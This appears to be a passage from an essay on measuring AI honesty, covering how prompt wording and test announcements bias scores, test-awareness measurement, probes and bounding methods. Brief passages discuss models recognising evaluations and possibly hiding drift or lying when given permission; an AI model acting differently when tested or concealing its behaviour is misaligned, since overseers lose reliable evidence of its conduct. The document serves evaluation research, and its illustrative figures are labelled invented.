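The interaction is the amount by which the naming effect changes when the prompt also announces a test. Interactions can be large. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, naming the Asch experiment raised the rate at which gpt-oss-120B followed the group from 0% to 83.3% when the task used lines, but only from 0% to 39.2% when it used invented symbols. Testing only one of these tasks would have given a poor estimate of the naming effect in the other.

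The tester also has to decide what counts as honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie under pressure, counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says when asked neutrally. Its honesty score is the share of answers that aren't lies, including evasive ones. If "Answer honestly" led a model that would have lied to refer the tenant to the landlord instead, this score would rise even though the tenant had learned nothing about the damp. In the example below, only true answers count as honest.

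### A worked example

The results for the first six prompts are invented, but a real test could produce them:

| Prompt | Honest answers |
|---|---|
| Plain | 55% |
| Notice | 58% |
| Naming | 74% |
| Both | 76% |
| Truth predicted | 80% |
| Lies predicted | 70% |

The 95% confidence interval for a difference between two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, with *n* scenarios each, is:

*p*₁ − *p*₂ ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

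For the naming effect, the square root is √(0.74 × 0.26/400 + 0.55 × 0.45/400) = 0.033, which gives a margin of 6.5 percentage points.

| Effect | Calculation | Estimate in points |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 58 − 55 | 3 ± 7 |
| Naming | 74 − 55 | 19 ± 6.5 |
| Opposite predictions | 80 − 70 | 10 ± 6 |
| Interaction | (76 − 58) − (74 − 55) | −1 ± 9 |

Naming honesty clearly raises the score. The notice may do nothing, or it may add as much as 10 points. The estimate of the interaction is too imprecise to rule out a fairly large effect in either direction. If the tester assumes there is no interaction, averaging the two estimates of the notice effect (58 − 55 and 76 − 74) gives a more precise estimate of 2.5 ± 4.6.

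The stated predictions also change the answers. Compared with the 76% for the prompt with both sentences, predicting truth adds 4 points and predicting lies removes 6. Neither change is significant by itself, but the 10-point difference between the two opposite predictions is. The reason for this difference is unclear, though the model may have taken "We expect models to lie" as permission to lie.

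If the control prompt gave 57%, 17 of the 19 points would depend on the word "honestly". If it gave 70%, most of the effect would come from adding any instruction about how to answer.

"Answer honestly" names the trait but is also a request, so the measured naming effect includes the model's compliance with that request. The tester could add an eighth prompt, "This measures your honesty", and compare it with "This is a test". Both present the task as a test and neither contains a request, so a difference in the model's answers would be better evidence that naming the trait has an effect by itself.

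These intervals assume 400 different scenarios per prompt. Running 10 scenarios 40 times each would also produce 400 answers, but with much less information, because a model tends to answer the same scenario in the same way. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan found that similarity between answers to paraphrases of one question could triple the variance of a comparison. That would widen the margin on the naming effect from 6.5 to about 11 points. Using the same 400 scenarios for every prompt and comparing the answers scenario by scenario usually narrows the margin, because differences in difficulty between scenarios cancel out.

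### Asking the model what is being studied

The tester also needs to know whether the added sentences changed what the model believes. To check, the tester can show the model each of the seven prompts in new conversations and ask what the prompt is for and which result the researchers expect. Separate conversations keep these questions from influencing the scored answers.

Asking a model what a prompt is for can create a belief about its purpose, because the model now has to come up with one. Donnelly and colleagues point out that the answer doesn't reveal what the model had recognised in the original conversation.

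Two ways of measuring awareness can give opposite rankings of the same models. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for the older Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

Li and colleagues treat the rate of awareness measured by direct questioning as an upper bound, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. The rate of spontaneous mentions gives a lower bound. For Opus 4.6, the true rate could be anywhere from 2.3% to 45.5%, and the upper bound holds only if the model answers honestly.

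The belief check is more useful for comparing prompts than for measuring awareness in any one of them. Suppose the model identifies honesty as the topic in 30% of conversations with the plain prompt and 95% with the naming prompt. The model clearly noticed the naming sentence, but the 65-point difference probably understates the sentence's effect, because asking about the topic is more likely to create a belief when the prompt leaves its purpose open. The tester should ask an open question, because a list of options that includes "honesty" would suggest the answer.

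### A second model reverses the ranking

Call the model in the example model A, and suppose the tester also tries a model B:

| Model | Plain | Naming | Naming effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 74% | +19 |
| B | 65% | 68% | +3 |

B leads by 10 ± 7 points with the plain prompt, while A leads by 6 ± 6 with the naming prompt, which is just short of significance. The naming effect is clearly larger in A than in B, by 16 ± 9 points, so a ranking based on the naming prompt partly reflects how strongly each model responds to the word "honestly".

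A's score of 74% is also a poor estimate of how often it would tell tenants the truth if the agency's prompt didn't mention honesty.

Comparing versions of one model with the same wording can also fail:

change in score = change in plain rate + change in naming effect

If the naming effect stays the same, it cancels out and the comparison is sound. But suppose a company trains a new version of A to follow instructions better. The plain rate stays at 55%, the naming effect grows from 19 to 27 points, and the score rises from 74% to 82%. The company would see an 8-point gain in honesty, although the model still lies just as often when nobody mentions honesty. The naming effect can also shrink as the plain rate rises, because a model that is already honest 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points.

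Real rankings change with the measuring procedure, though mostly among models with similar scores. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models under different combinations of benchmark and scoring method. One model trained for finance moved across nine positions, while Gemma-2-IT was always among the three safest. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models using 12 differently worded instructions for the AI judge. Agreement between the rankings averaged 0.89 on Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order, and most reversals were among models in the middle of the ranking.

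Neither study varied what the tested models were told about the trait. The Asch experiment comes closer to doing so, because the three models looked equally independent until the prompt named the experiment.

### More scenarios don't remove the bias

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. If the tester ran model A on 40,000 scenarios with the naming prompt, the margin of error would shrink to 0.4 points. The score would be very reliable but still 19 points above the plain rate. Repeating the test can't reveal this bias, because every run includes the same sentence. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems with AI evaluations, also calls reliability "necessary but insufficient".

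*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows how large the gap between reliability and validity can be. Noël studied linear probes like the one Heidari and colleagues built from pairs of test and real-use prompts. He wrote six ways of announcing a test and six of suggesting real use, combined them into 36 pairs, and put identical tasks inside each.

Probes that used the same pair of wordings on different tasks had almost identical directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction). When the probes used different pairs of wordings, the similarity averaged only 0.37. Testing a single pair would therefore have made the method look almost perfectly reproducible.

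Researchers use such probes to ask whether larger models are more aware of being tested, and the choice of wording could also reverse the answer. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between size and probe score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the wording, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Four models are very few for a correlation, but Noël also found correlations of both signs in two other model families, one of them with six sizes.

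Noël then estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well differences between the four models would hold up with new wordings and new tasks. The usual design, with one pair of wordings and one set of tasks, scored 0.018. Unlimited tasks would raise this only to 0.021, but unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. These numbers apply to probes on small models, and tests that score answers may be less sensitive to wording. Using several wordings should still help with those tests. To measure the effect of naming honesty, for example, a tester should try several sentences, such as "Be truthful" and "Don't lie", and report how much the effect varies.

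### Putting limits on the effect of a prediction

A researcher can also use opposite predictions to estimate what participants would do if they had no wish to please. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth told some participants that the researchers expected them to give or invest more than they normally would, and told others that the researchers expected less. What participants would do without either message, which the paper calls the "natural" action, should lie between the two results.

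The method rests on two main assumptions. With *a*⁺ for average behaviour when the researchers predict a high value, *a*⁻ when they predict a low one, and *a* when they predict nothing:

monotonicity: *a*⁻ ≤ *a* ≤ *a*⁺

bounding: *a*⁻ ≤ natural action ≤ *a*⁺

Monotonicity means that people, on average, don't do the opposite of what the researchers predict. Bounding also requires the stated prediction to be at least as informative as any hints already in the experiment, so that it can override them. A third assumption, that a wider gap between *a*⁻ and *a*⁺ means a larger hidden effect, is needed only to compare the size of the bias between tasks or groups.

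Monotonicity mostly held in people. In one experiment, participants made a choice, then made it again after the researchers told them they would "do us a favor" by going higher or lower. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't move, and 5% moved the other way. Across the 11 tasks, this wording produced an average gap of 0.6 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 when the researchers only stated an expectation.

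In the worked example, the limits are 70% and 80%. The prompt with both sentences gives 76%, which is between them, as monotonicity requires. If bounding also holds, the model's honesty rate with those two sentences would still be between 70% and 80%, apart from sampling error, if no guess about the predicted result influenced its answers. The plain rate of 55% is outside these limits because both prediction prompts also contain "Answer honestly", and the limits don't correct for the effect of naming the trait, only for the influence of a prediction.

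The tester could try to bound the plain rate by adding each prediction to the plain prompt. But "We expect models to lie" brings up honesty as much as "We expect models to tell the truth" does, and either could make the model more honest. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth note that the method can fail if the statement changes the natural action itself. If both rates were above 55%, the tester would know that monotonicity had failed. Nobody can test bounding directly, because the natural action is unobservable.

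Contrary reactions are a bigger problem with models than with people. In a large human sample, the few people who do the opposite of what is predicted are outnumbered, but a single model may do the opposite in most of its runs, which would swap the upper and lower limits. Gemini 3.1 Pro's overcorrection in the Donation Bet suggests that this can happen, so a tester should check monotonicity separately for each model.

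Limits can also show whether this kind of bias could change a ranking. Suppose model B's honesty rates under the two predictions are 66% and 70%. Then A's lead is at least 70 − 70 = 0 points and at most 80 − 66 = 14. The same calculation supported one of the human findings, that paying people for a typing task increased their effort. The increase was between 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations with the milder statements and between 0.23 and 1.21 with the stronger ones, so even the wider limits excluded zero. The 2026 review by de Quidt and colleagues recommends such methods when good design still leaves doubts about demand effects.

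### Checking the test against known changes

A test that gives the same result whatever the wording may still be a poor one, because it might also give the same result however honest the model is. Similarly, *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that an AI judge's verdict should stay the same when an edit changes only the style of a claim, but change when the edit alters what is claimed.

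Kaplan checked for both kinds of failure in a test for "disposition drift", a change in a model's tendencies after further training. One part of the test has 30 questions about self-interest, each in six paraphrases. An answer counts as aligned if the model declines resources or influence beyond what its task needs.

In the null test, each model answered every question twice under the same conditions, so the true difference between its two sets of answers was zero. Across 40 models and settings, the measured difference on self-interest averaged 0.6 points, and the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 cases, the number expected by chance.

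Kaplan also calculated the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 times the standard error. For self-interest, this change ranged from about 3 to 11 points. In the honesty example, the same calculation gives about 10 points for the notice effect, so an estimate of 3 ± 7 isn't evidence that the notice has no effect. Reliably detecting a true effect of 3 points would take about 4,300 scenarios per prompt.

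To see whether the test responds to real changes, Kaplan created some of known strength. Each version of a model trained on answers to the same 6,000 medical questions, but with a different share of subtly harmful advice. The table shows how much less often Qwen3.5-9B gave the aligned answer on self-interest than a version trained only on correct advice:

| Harmful share of training answers | Drop with reasoning off (points) | Drop with reasoning on (points) |
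|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 | 0 |
| 50% | 15 | 1 |
| 75% | 30 | 1 |
| 90% | 36 | 9 |
| 100% | 43 | 12 |

With reasoning off, the drop grew steadily with the share of harmful advice, but with reasoning on, the test detected no drop until that share reached 90%. One reason is that reasoning raised every version's score towards the top of the scale, where there is little room for differences, though Kaplan thinks this explains only part of the result.

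A naming instruction could hide differences in the same way. The tester could train versions of model A on increasing shares of dishonest answers and run each with the plain and naming prompts. If "Answer honestly" brought every version up to 95%, the tester could no longer tell them apart by their scores on the naming prompt.

Two AI judges rated how likely Kaplan's questions were to come from a test, and the average rating was 6 out of 7. But across the 30 self-interest questions, this rating had essentially no correlation with the amount of drift. When the prompt contained 100 examples of harmful medical advice, the models' reasoning mentioned tests on 75% of questions, more than in any other condition, yet there was no drift.

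This is only mildly reassuring, because the study had no real user questions to compare against. If a model hid some of its drift on anything that resembled a test, all 30 questions could understate the drift by a similar amount, and the correlation would still be zero. Kaplan acknowledges that the instrument would fail if a model recognised the test and deliberately hid its drift. Rewriting the questions to look like real use could help if the task stays the same.

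### When the questions contain the answer

All seven honesty prompts use the same kinds of scenario, so comparing them can't reveal a problem with the scenarios. Suppose the tester thinks of honesty mainly as admitting bad news and writes only scenarios like the one about damp. A model that readily lists drawbacks will score well, even if it also invents qualifications for the letting agent. The tester may then conclude that honest models are the ones that admit bad news, but the choice of scenarios guaranteed that result.

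Sharma, Mampally and colleagues warn in *Behavioral Coherence* that an evaluation of this kind can "recover the structure it supplied". They recommend starting from an established questionnaire, which has fixed wording and scoring and human data for comparison. In their study, five models completed a questionnaire about abortion stigma on behalf of 627 invented women. Worry about other people's judgement was the lowest of the four scores in the original human sample but the highest for most of the models. The researchers hadn't written the questions, so they couldn't have built this pattern into them.

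A weakness of established questionnaires is that models may have seen them in training. Salecha and colleagues found that several models could recognise a personality survey from five of its statements. Even if a questionnaire works in people, it may not measure the same thing in a model. For tests of honesty, one compromise would be to have several people write new scenarios from a shared definition, without telling them which result the tester expects. Reverse-worded statements and equally attractive answers can reduce other biases, but they don't help if the trait is defined too narrowly.

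### Honest by default or honest when asked

The 74% score is arguably fine as it is, because people do ask models to be honest, and the naming prompt measures how a model answers when they do.

This is correct, but it supports a narrower claim. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* explains the modern view that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score rather than to the test alone. The 74% is valid evidence of how often model A tells the truth in such scenarios when the prompt says "Answer honestly". If the letting agency puts that sentence in its own prompt, 74% is the right figure and 55% would be too low. But the 74% isn't valid evidence of how honest the model is by default, which matters to a tenant who can't see or change the agency's prompt.

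*The MASK Benchmark* measured honesty with and without an instruction to respond in an "honest and truthful" way. The instruction raised the honesty score by 12.2% in Llama-2-7B and by 8.8% in Llama-2-13B. These models date from 2023, so the size of the effect may be very different today. The paper argues that models should be honest without such an instruction. If so, developers should try to improve the score measured without it.

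Which of the two example models is more honest in practice depends on how often prompts ask for honesty. If a share *x* of them do, the average honesty rates are:

model A: 55 + 19*x*

model B: 65 + 3*x*

If 10% of prompts ask for honesty, A tells the truth 56.9% of the time and B 65.3%. A overtakes B only if more than 62.5% of prompts ask for honesty. A company that knows roughly how its customers write prompts can choose between the models even though the two rankings disagree.

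A model may also have no single default. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B compare 15 countries on various traits and tested whether each country's rank changed. Rewording the prompt made a significant difference in 8.9% of cases, while changing the model's supposed deployment context did so in 35.6%. The plain rate of 55% may therefore apply only to settings like the letting agency. To find out how honest model A is as a tutor, the tester would have to write tutoring scenarios and run them with the tutoring company's actual system prompt.
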